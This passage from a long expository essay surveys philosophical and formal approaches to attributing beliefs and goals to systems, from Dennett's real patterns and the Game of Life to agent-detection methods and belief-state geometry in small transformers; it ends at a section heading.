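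The saving shrinks as the noise increases. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 73 bits on average. It needs about 730 at 25 per cent and all 900 at 50 per cent, where the rule saves nothing and the bars have disappeared. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The sender can't cheat by giving one picture a short name, because a system that could name every possible picture would need names as long as the pictures.

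On this criterion, the Martians give us no reason to doubt that people have beliefs, because a short description of human behaviour exists even if the Martians can use the long one instead.

His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off. That rule is the grid's entire physics, so an observer can know the microscopic dynamics perfectly. Some arrangements of cells behave like lasting objects. A five-cell "glider" moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself.

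Enthusiasts have proved that such parts can make up a general-purpose computer. One estimate puts a self-reproducing version at about 10¹³ cells. It could run a chess program, and an observer who recognised the arrangement as a chess player could predict its next move by working out a good one, instead of applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks.

This prediction can fail, because the program may play badly or a stray glider may wreck the computer mid-game. The rule for single cells has no exceptions, but the regularities of gliders and chess moves hold only if nothing interferes, so these levels are not strictly closed. Dennett accepts such errors in exchange for a much shorter description, whereas the consistency test allows none.

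### A physicist with no idea of minds

McGregor and Chrisley argue that physical reasoning can itself lead to something like beliefs and goals. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who reasons well about physics but has no concept of wanting or believing anything. She studies a small blob on the floor below a box. Inside the box, a ball rolls down a rugged surface and leaves by one of two chutes within five seconds. In over 90 per cent of trials, the blob is under the correct chute within five seconds. She doesn't know how the blob works, but she knows its top speed.

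She wants to predict where the blob will be after three seconds. She knows where it starts and where it will probably end up, and its speed limits how far it can stray in between. So she predicts that it will already be on the side of the correct chute.

McGregor and Chrisley also give a simple numerical version, in which the blob goes either left or right and can reach only the chute on that side. Half of all releases are "left" releases, which send the ball left 99 per cent of the time, and the blob ends up under the ball's chute in 90 per cent of trials. The blob can go right after a "left" release only if it misses the ball or the ball goes right. These happen in at most 10 + 1 = 11 per cent of all trials. Since "left" releases make up 50 per cent of trials, the blob goes left after at least 39 in every 50 of them, or 78 per cent.

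This already resembles reasoning from a goal. In principle the scientist could work from the ball's release settings, but the settings that lead to the left chute have no visible pattern, and a list of them would be far longer than the rule "the blob goes where the ball comes out."

The scientist needs something like the concept of belief once she interferes with the ball. The box closes soon after the ball's release, and she then switches on a magnetic field inside it, which diverts the ball to the other chute. The box is lined with lead and hangs in a vacuum, so she has good reason to think that nothing about the change reaches the blob. The blob should therefore move as it would have without the field and go to the wrong chute. To predict this, she has to imagine the ball falling without the field and ask what would have put the blob under it. The imagined situation serves as a belief,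 and being under the ball serves as a goal.

The scientist gets this far without knowing anything about the blob's inner states, so her evidence is much coarser than the consistency test requires. But the argument applies only where reasoning from the outcome is the most practical way to predict, so it doesn't apply to a Martian who could easily calculate the blob's path from its parts. McGregor and Chrisley decline to say whether the blob itself has beliefs.

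### Stability and the choice of observer

Real physicists don't work as the Martians do, and beim Graben (2018) argues in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* that even Martians would have to develop statistical physics and the theory of fluids. On his account, a higher-level description requires both the laws of particles and a choice of context in which certain coarse states are stable. Temperature, for instance, makes sense for a gas in equilibrium, where a vast number of particle arrangements count as the same state.

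His example is a physics experiment in which tiny nickel balls, floating on water in an alternating magnetic field, assemble themselves into snakes. If a plastic bead attaches to one end of a snake, the snake starts to swim, picks up loose balls, grows and speeds up. The experimenters can explain all this with established physics, yet one of them joked about a snake's bad temper. Swapping two of the nickel balls wouldn't change what the snake does, so the snake is a pattern that many different arrangements of matter can produce.

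beim Graben calls such a system rational because it takes the most efficient path for getting rid of the energy supplied to it. This is a weak standard. By his own account, a layer of water heated from below meets it when it starts to circulate in rolls.

For true believers he adds a much stronger condition, that the attribution of beliefs must still hold when the observer changes. A true believer must be able to take the intentional stance towards itself, and if A can take it towards B, B must be able to take it towards A. This excludes the snakes and the heated water. It probably excludes a mouse too, because a mouse can't interpret the people watching it, although the intentional stance predicts mice rather well. The condition seems to describe creatures that understand one another, which is more than having beliefs requires.

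### Whether the patterns make beliefs real

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a centre of gravity by taking an object apart, but physicists use it because it summarises real forces. He contrasts it with an equally exact but useless point, the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. He thinks beliefs, like centres of gravity, are very useful for describing the world, and he calls this view mild realism. Jerry Fodor sets a stricter condition, that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, something like sentences in a language of thought.

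Mild realism allows two incompatible patterns to be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret the same woman differently and bet on what she will do. Each is usually right and treats the failures as noise. They may disagree about important decisions, yet neither does better in the long run. Dennett holds that no deeper fact then makes one of them right about what she believes. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Brown and Jones differ more than the scales do, because they predict different actions. The confident and undecided readings of the boiler counter fall between these two cases, since they attribute different beliefs but predict the same outputs.

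John Searle rejects this approach. He distinguishes the content a person's thoughts have in themselves from the content people attribute to other things when they talk about them. Someone may say that a dry lawn is thirsty, but the lawn doesn't want anything. In the same way, a thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold exists only for those who interpret it. His claim about the wall that runs Wordstar extends the point to computation, which he thinks also depends on an observer's interpretation.

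Dennett can answer that the success of the intentional stance is still an objective fact. He also denies that people have the special kind of content Searle reserves for them. In his view, what a person's beliefs are about depends on what that person is connected to, as it does for a thermostat, and the purposes behind those beliefs come from natural selection. Bennett accepts the claim about connections but doubts the one about natural selection, since people attributed beliefs to one another for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution.

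The consistency test partly supports each side. Some interpretations of the difference counter fail it however the observer labels the hidden possibilities, but the observer is free to choose those labels. On that point, Searle is right about the formal theory. Dennett looks to the system's surroundings for an answer, but Searle would say that they supply causes and effects but no meaning.

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would talk as intelligently as a person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own, because the people who compiled the conversations had done all the thinking. If he is right, successfully predicting a system from the intentional stance isn't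 enough to show that it has beliefs.

One reply is that no such machine could exist. If someone can choose among only 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the table must cover 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett, without mentioning Block, makes the more general point that small additions to what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, so a brain of limited size must represent things in some compact and extendable way. In practice, then, rich behaviour is good evidence about what is inside a system. Block can answer that he was asking what intelligence is, and that even an impossible machine may show that intelligence isn't only a matter of behaviour.

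Looking inside the table doesn't immediately help, because its state is in effect a list of everything typed so far. This makes it a recording machine, which can pass the consistency test as a reasoner with any prior and any model. Pull-back doesn't exclude it either, because a list of +1s and −1s maps onto the difference counter, and the difference still evolves independently of the list's other details. An observer could require that histories warranting the same belief lead to the same state, as they do in the difference counter but never in the table. But a good reasoner who also kept a complete diary would fail this requirement if the diary counted as part of the system.

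Perhaps there is no settled way to apply the concept of belief to such a machine. McCarthy argues in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that terms like "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories, and that anyone who uses them beyond the range of those theories has to improvise. Within that range, he thought, people need surprisingly little physics, and most of the analysis would be compatible with the ancient Greek belief that thinking takes place in the liver.

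## Can beliefs and goals be attributed from behaviour alone?

If people can interpret one another while believing that thought takes place in the liver, an observer might not need to know anything about a system's insides to interpret it. This would help a lot in practice, because behaviour is usually much easier to observe than what happens inside.

How much an observer can infer about a system's beliefs and goals depends on how much of its behaviour they know. A recording of one afternoon contains far less information than a policy, which specifies what the system would do after every possible sequence of inputs.

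### Environments with a success event

McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, including the probability of each action after inputs the system never receives. They ignore internal states, so Stich's robots Ruth and Sally, which act alike but compute differently, have the same policy and receive the same interpretations.

To interpret a policy, the observer invents an environment that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor values. At each step, an event called success may also occur, but the system can't sense it. The attributed goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other policy is more likely to achieve this in the invented environment, the observer may treat the system as if it believed it was there and wanted success.

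A single invented environment therefore represents both what the system believes and what it wants. Like the POMDPs that Biehl and Virgo attribute to machines, this environment does not have to resemble the system's real surroundings.

### Why every deterministic policy fits

The main theorem is that a policy is the only optimal one for some such environment exactly when it is deterministic. The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses a very simple environment. For a thermostat that always switches the boiler on after cool air and off after warm air, the environment would send cool and warm air at random and give a 3/4 chance of success at every step. If the thermostat ever broke this rule, success would become impossible from the next step onwards.

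The actual thermostat never breaks this rule, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy might break the rule before it has succeeded. For instance, a policy that first breaks the rule on its third action has a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of not having succeeded by then, in which case it never will. The thermostat's own policy is therefore the only one certain to succeed.

A policy that involves chance can't be the only optimal one. Suppose a contact closes in cool air with probability 0.9. Its chance of success is a weighted average of those of two other policies, one that always closes at that point and one that never does. At least one of these must do at least as well as the average. The contact's policy can still be optimal alongside others, and in an environment where success never happens, every policy is optimal.

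McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It implies that agents do not behave in a distinctive way that a test could detect. A lamp that turns on and off at alternate presses is as good an agent by this standard as a chess program, since each is the only optimal policy for some environment. This resembles the earlier result that every deterministic machine solves some POMDP, and the problem is no easier to avoid when only the behaviour is known.

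They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real system as believing that all hope is lost unless it acts exactly as it does. But their framework only lists the permissible interpretations and can't rank them. It also can't distinguish between beliefs that are true in the same circumstances. A person may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the framework treats these as the same belief.

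### Beliefs that depend on the goal

In the consistency test, the observer has to check that beliefs update correctly, but here a similar property follows from optimality. If a policy is optimal for an environment, then after any action and input, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, taking account of the action and the sensor value, but is also made on the assumption that success has not yet happened, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering.

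In their example, a system gains nothing from a second success. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to environment X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise the step fails and leads to environment Y, where only action B would bring success. The system's sensors can't tell X from Y. Assuming the right action always works, choosing B makes at least one success certain, while choosing A leaves its probability at 0.9. B is therefore the better choice, even though ordinary updating gives X a probability of 0.9.

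An optimal system therefore chooses B, as if it were certain of being in Y. Value-laden filtering gives this belief, since a system that has not succeeded must be in Y. An outside observer who saw the same signals would still think X much more likely.

The observer can avoid this peculiarity by attributing a slightly different environment, in which a second success never occurs, so that ordinary updating works. The system then believes with probability 0.9 that it is in X, but it still chooses B because it has nothing to gain in X. The same action fits both certainty that it is in Y and a strong belief that it is in X, and observing more behaviour will not distinguish them.

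Value-laden filtering can fail for systems with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with infinitely many identical exits. The driver wants to take the second exit but has no memory, so can't tell whether any exits have gone by. A driver who always turns off will leave at the first exit, and one who never turns off will miss them all. If the driver turns off with probability p at every exit, the chance of leaving at the second is (1 − p) × p, which is highest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2.

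Among drivers without memory, this random policy is the only optimal one. Once the driver has passed the first exit, success in the updated environment requires turning off at the next. The driver will do so with probability 1/2, but a driver who turned off with probability 0.9 would do better. The policy is no longer optimal in the updated environment, so the observer can't say that the driver's beliefs have been updated in this way.

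The proof of the theorem about updating relies on splicing policies together. If a better policy were available after the first step, the system could have followed its old policy until then and switched, so the old policy would not have been optimal. A memoryless driver can't make this switch, because passing one exit and turning off at the next requires remembering the first. McGregor and colleagues show that value-laden filtering always works when the class of available policies allows such splicing.

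The driver example also shows how a system's limits might make its behaviour more informative. A policy that involves chance can be the only optimal one among memoryless policies, but never among all policies. McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality may eventually help to pick out the better interpretations. But to use it, an observer has to know something about the system's limits, such as how much it can remember.

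### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues need far less behaviour, because they compare descriptions of a single trajectory. They give "agent" and "device" equal prior probabilities and apply Bayes' rule. They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons.

A device description specifies the triangle's next move as a function of its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With 24 situations and four possible moves, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. An agent description assigns the triangle the goal of reaching one of four balloons, and the observer uses the map to work out the best moves for that goal. Both kinds of description allow for mistakes, and the observer averages over how common they might be.

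The scores below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description gives to the trajectory. Lower scores are better, and a description that scores d lower than another is favoured by odds of e^d to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
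| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct route favours "agent" over "device" by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route was also classified as the work of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few devices would have got there. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device.

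Some classifications depend heavily on which descriptions the observer allows. The triangle that changed direction has an agent score of 30.3 only if agents may switch goals. Without switching, the score is 92.1, and "device" fits much better. Bayes' rule only compares the available descriptions, so the better one may still fit poorly. The random triangle, for example, gets a probability of 0.92 of being a device, but giving each move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6 and beat both kinds of description.

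The most common objection is that Orseau and colleagues picked the four goals by hand. A triangle that headed for an empty corner would fit none of them. But if the observer allows every possible goal, one will be to make exactly the moves the triangle made. This goal predicts the trajectory perfectly, much as the testing environment does for a thermostat.

The general version of the theory tries to prevent this by giving longer descriptions a lower prior probability. But if only length matters, adding a fixed-length program that works out the best action for any goal turns any agent description into a device description. The agent description can therefore be shorter by at most a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises devices for computing time. However, they warn that everything may then look like an agent, because agent descriptions are not penalised for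 the time needed to work out the best action. As one possible remedy, they suggest counting the length of the goal twice. A different penalty would move the boundary between agents and devices.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* questions whether observers can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle. The theorem means that the result of the calculation must depend mostly on the prior probabilities. It doesn't refute the calculation, since Orseau and colleagues never assumed that only agents are optimal for something.

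The experiments also assume that the triangle's beliefs are true, because the observer calculates the best moves from the true map. A triangle with a false map would look like a bad agent or a device. The agent descriptions allow only random mistakes, whereas people tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly.

### Separating goals from irrationality

Systematic mistakes cause a deeper problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and limitations. They ask whether perfect knowledge of the environment and the person's policy would determine the reward function.

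Behaviour alone doesn't determine an agent's goals, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Suppose a chess player usually loses to strong opponents. One observer may say that she wants to win but plays imperfectly. Another may say that she wants to lose, but in every position makes the move she would make if she wanted to win. Both accounts predict the same move in every position, so watching more games won't show which is right.

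The natural remedy is to prefer the simpler account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The account on which the chess player wants to lose only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is about equally simple. Some other accounts are probably simpler than both:

- The player wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual moves whatever the reward.
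- The player wants to make exactly the moves that she makes, and her planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The player wants to avoid making those moves, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three accounts need little more information than a description of her policy. Any account that predicts her policy must contain at least that much, so none can be much shorter than these. A sensible account has to include more, such as the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the exact size of that difference.

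Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, and support this with informal arguments. They prove the point about the minus signs, but the proof depends on the programming language. A language designed for the purpose might give the sensible account the shortest program, so they consider only reasonable languages, in which simple operations such as changing a sign can be written briefly. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

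One reply is that people often agree when they interpret each other. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as rational. They argue that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption. But people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and even one person's judgements of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

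Another reply is that apparent biases might result from people making the best use of limited time and brainpower. If so, an observer could assume that people are rational within their limits and infer their goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possible in theory but extremely hard in practice. The observer would also have to assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann reject.

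The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the chess player, because they have to know whether she would rather win or lose. It makes no practical difference to someone who only wants to predict her moves. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up, compares this to a physicist's choice between two theories that make identical predictions.

Biehl and Virgo's definition excludes the chess player who wants to lose, because it requires choices to be optimal for the attributed goal. But it still lets us interpret deterministic machines as wanting to do whatever they do, so knowing a system's inner dynamics doesn't fully solve the problem either.

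### Whether the system would have adapted

A stone may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but nobody would say that it is trying to stop the water. It would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. By contrast, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

They object that Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system does and might therefore count the stone as an agent. They add that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour can already be described so briefly that no goal could give a shorter description.

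In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares of slippery ice and can go left or right. It ends up on the side it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of getting the cheese, and going left gives it a 0.3 chance.

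If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left most of the time, a mouse that knows this will go left. If the cheese is usually on the right, but the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, it should also go left, in order to slide right. A mouse that switches to going left in both cases seems to choose its direction because of where it will end up.

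Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means:

- The experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same on both sides. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.
- The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. It then has no reason to respond even to changes in where the cheese is, so its earlier responses depended on what its choice could achieve.

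Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the results of all such tests to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it is correct under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents respond optimally to every change, and that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one, so that its behaviour changes only when it has a reason to.

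Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, when an AI system learns by trial and error, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes. AlphaGo's policy network would therefore probably not count as an agent once its training was over, although Orseau and colleagues consider it better described as one.

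Which agents the algorithm finds also depends on which variables the observer includes. In one common design for learning systems, a component called the actor chooses actions and another called the critic estimates the reward of each. If the description includes both, the algorithm finds two agents, an actor whose goal is to follow the critic's estimates and a critic whose goal is to make those estimates accurate. With a coarser description of the same system, it finds only one agent.

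The observer must be able to change the mouse's environment and let the mouse learn of the change, but doesn't need to know anything about its brain. If the mouse fails to adapt, it might not be an agent, or it might not have noticed the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest placing it on the ice repeatedly until its behaviour settles, and note that perfect precision would require infinitely many repetitions. If the relevant adaptation happened during evolution, nobody can rerun that process with different physics.

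### Recovering a model of the world from a policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns an observer who knows the environment and the policy and wants to infer the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead consider an observer who knows the policy and the goal and wants to infer a model of the environment.

They consider agents that receive a goal as an instruction and act on it. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. It may also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent must be competent but need not be fully rational. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

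The observer learns about the environment by giving the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, an agent on the mouse's ice might have to choose between slipping at most k times in 100 attempts and slipping more than k times. If the chance of a slip is 0.25, a good agent will prefer "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 40. The observer can infer the chance of slipping from the value of k at which the agent switches, which will be near 25.

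Richens and colleagues prove that such choices determine every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a P of 0.25 and a depth of 101, an agent with the best possible chance of success has an error of at most about 0.06. If its chance of success is half the best possible, the limit rises to about 0.09, but a depth of 10,001 brings it below 0.01. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have an accurate model even if it often fails. At a depth of 101, though, even an agent with the best possible chance of success may know almost nothing about rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit is about 0.0045, more than four times P.

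Richens and colleagues show that the behaviour of an agent that considers only the next step reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. In experiments with more capable agents, they recovered accurate models even from some that fell well short of the required competence.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to less general agents, to agents that see only part of the state, and to agents that randomise, although randomising makes the recovered model less accurate. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) used a related method that varies the environment instead of the goal. The method mixes two interventions in different proportions to find the proportion at which the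 best decision changes.

These results give stronger conclusions than McGregor and colleagues' framework because they rest on stronger assumptions. The recovered model is close to the truth only because the agent succeeds in its real environment. An agent with a badly wrong model would fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply. The observer must also be able to set the agent's goals, which is possible with a robot that follows instructions but hardly possible with a mouse.

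The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent has an inner structure that works like a map. A lookup table like Block's, with an entry for every goal and every history, would contain the same information.

The methods differ in what the observer has to know and in what they can establish:

| Method | What the observer must know | What the method can establish |
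|---|---|---|
| Agents against devices | One trajectory, a map and a list of possible goals | Which of the listed descriptions predicts the trajectory better |
| Environments with a success event | The whole policy | Whether the policy is optimal for a given environment and goal |
| Planners and rewards | The whole policy and the environment | What the system wants, but only with added assumptions about its rationality |
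| Causal discovery of agents | How the policy responds when someone changes the world | Which variables are decisions and which are goals |
| Recovering a world model | The policy for many assigned goals, and that the agent is competent at them | The approximate transition probabilities of the real environment |
| Consistency test | The inner dynamics and the outputs | Whether the internal states fit given beliefs and a given goal |

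## What has been found in real systems?

The consistency test requires knowing a system's inner dynamics, which researchers know for very few systems. They know every law that governs patterns in a cellular automaton, and they can read an artificial neural network's rule from a file. They have good equations for parts of a bacterium, but only fragments for a brain. If not knowing the dynamics were the main obstacle to attributing beliefs, the attributions should be most secure for cellular automata, followed by neural networks, bacteria and then brains.

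### A glider in the Game of Life

Dennett used the Game of Life as a world whose physics an observer can know perfectly. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer (2014) treated the game's five-cell glider as a toy model of a living thing. He followed the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that an organism "knows" a situation if the situation changes the organism without destroying it.

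A glider alternates between two shapes, a wedge and a rocket. Each can face four ways and be left- or right-handed, which gives sixteen states. Twenty-four cells surround it, and each is on or off, so there are 16,777,216 possible surroundings. Beer tried all of them on both shapes. All but 93,788 destroy the glider whichever shape it has. The rest fall into six classes, according to what they do to it:

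| Class | Shape before | Number of surroundings | Shape after | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge | 8,320 | Rocket | Kept |
| Blue | Wedge | 21,112 | Wedge | Kept |
| Brown | Wedge | 8,192 | Rocket | Reversed |
| Orange | Wedge | 34,816 | Rocket | Reversed |
| Grey | Rocket | 15,456 | Wedge | Kept |
| Green | Rocket | 7,040 | Rocket | Reflected |

(The numbers add up to more than 93,788 because 1,148 surroundings are black for a wedge and grey for a rocket.) Black and grey surroundings have the same effect as empty space.

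Beer does not attribute probabilities to the glider, but he supplies everything the consistency test requires. The glider is a deterministic machine with sixteen states, and the observer knows for certain which transitions are impossible, whereas noise and finite data usually leave some doubt.

Suppose an observer interprets the glider as learning about a fixed fact, such as whether the distant parts of the grid are crowded, and treats every surrounding as possible. Take the state with the highest belief that they are crowded. Under Bayes' rule, the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one. None can be higher than the highest, so none can be lower either, and every state that might come next has the same belief. Beer found that some series of at most four surroundings will take a glider from any state to any other. All sixteen states must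 therefore stand for one belief, which makes the interpretation trivial. (Including a seventeenth state for a destroyed glider doesn't change this.)

If the hidden fact can change, the trick used for the lamp also works here, with a hidden flag that turns whenever the glider turns. So complete knowledge of the dynamics rules out a large family of interpretations, but not those with a changing hidden fact like this flag, which nobody would take seriously.

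Knowing the rules of the Game of Life doesn't determine what a glider's states are. Beer describes three ways to count them. If position on the grid matters, there are sixteen for each location. If only shape, orientation and handedness matter, there are sixteen in total. But a glider cannot detect its own orientation or handedness, so perhaps it has only two states, wedge and rocket, in which case the six classes collapse to four. Beer also had to choose the glider's boundary. People usually apply the word "glider" to the cells that are on, but he includes the neighbouring cells that must stay off for the pattern to survive.

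How much a glider's state reveals about its past also depends on which surroundings are considered, even though the glider's rule stays the same. Beer first imposed any survivable class of surroundings at each step. Different histories then begin to converge on the same state at the third step, so an observer can infer less and less from the glider's state about what it has met. He then set only the first surroundings, in an otherwise empty grid, and let the Game of Life's own rule produce the rest. Of the 72,440 surroundings that a wedge survives for one step, only 4,458 let it survive a second and 2,241 let it survive more than ten. In this case, an observer who knows the starting state can recover the entire sequence of classes from the glider's present state.

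Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, worked out every possible joint history of a glider and its environment on very small grids. Any combinations of glider state and surroundings from which the glider survives forever would form a regulating set, so the good regulator theorem would give each glider state a list of surroundings that the glider "believes" it might be in. The observer normally has to choose what counts as success, but Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, derive the conditions for a glider's survival from the pattern itself. That could remove one choice, provided the observer accepts survival as the goal.

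### Belief states in small transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens (symbols or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the network's file can calculate all of these activations.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which have hidden states that change at random and emit symbols with fixed probabilities. Because they had defined these models themselves, they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian observer would believe about the hidden state after any sequence.

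One illustration is a source that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who has seen nothing gives the next digit an even chance of being 0. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random digit comes next, and also gives it an even chance of being 0. The two observers make the same prediction about the next digit but have different beliefs about where the source is in its cycle, so only the second can be sure that the digit after that will be 0.

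In the main experiment, the source had three hidden states and three symbols. Each ideal belief consists of three probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this source the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues took the 64 activations in the transformer's last layer and used linear regression to find the weighted sums that best matched the three probabilities. These sums reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted to a fifth of the data worked about as well on the other four-fifths. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle.

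They also used a source that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 ideal beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the beliefs read from the transformer closely matched distances between the ideal ones, with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, and 1 is perfect). They matched distances between next-bit predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The transformer therefore represented differences between beliefs that did not affect its next prediction, though the regression recovered these differences only when it used the activations of all the layers together.

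In terms of the consistency test, the regression provides an interpretation map and the hidden Markov model is the attributed model. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. They also note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences, and they expect a transformer's activations to match the smallest one.

Passing the exact test would mean very little for a transformer whose context isn't yet full. A transformer's activations at one token don't determine those at the next, because the network also uses what it computed for every earlier token. Its state, in the sense the test needs, is therefore the whole stored record. Until the context is full, that makes it a recording machine, which can pass the exact test under any prior and any model. The regression is more informative because its map is so simple, and a simple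 map isn't guaranteed to work. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, built by hand to solve the three-bit task perfectly, in which the beliefs can't be read off linearly.

### How a transformer approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but a transformer processes all its tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how one-layer transformers handle this difference. The first stage, attention, starts from the belief an observer would have with no evidence. It then adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only evidence, and shrinks the corrections for older tokens.

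This is different from Bayes' rule, as the draughty room with a 10 per cent chance of switching shows. Two steps of cool air should raise the belief that the room is cold from 0.5 to about 0.92. A single step would raise it to 0.8, a correction of 0.3, and the possible switch shrinks the older correction to 0.24. Adding them gives

0.5 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.04,

which isn't even a probability. In the transformers, a second stage that works on each token separately then bends these sums into approximately the right beliefs.

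The theory predicted that in one of the sources, a token's influence would fall by 45 per cent with each further step, and the trained transformer's attention followed that curve closely. Attention can't be negative, so the theory also predicted that one attention unit would not be enough for sources in which a token's influence should alternate between positive and negative. Transformers with one unit did worse on these sources, and those with two reached the predicted solution.

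This is much stronger evidence than a regression alone, because it shows how the network produces the beliefs. It also shows that an exact interpretation of the final activations would misdescribe the process, because no single step inside the network takes an old belief and a new token and returns the posterior.

In older recurrent networks, the state does pass from one step to the next, so the definition applies directly. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same arrangement of beliefs in transformers and in several kinds of recurrent network. The angles between beliefs matched the theory with an R² of at least 0.99, while networks with random weights fit poorly.

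One of their sources can be generated from the state of a single quantum bit, but not by any hidden Markov model with finitely many states. The networks are ordinary computer programs, yet their activations matched updates to the quantum state better than updates to a classical approximation. A quantum state is not a probability distribution over hidden facts, but Riechers and colleagues point out that it still fixes a probability for every possible future. An observer can therefore say what the network predicts, but there is no finite list of hidden facts for the network to have beliefs about.

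*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains why good prediction should lead to this geometry. Two contexts that produce nearby states must have similar futures. This makes the match less mysterious, but it also means the same geometry would appear whether we called it a belief or just a summary of the past that is useful for prediction.

### Reading a belief and showing that the network uses it

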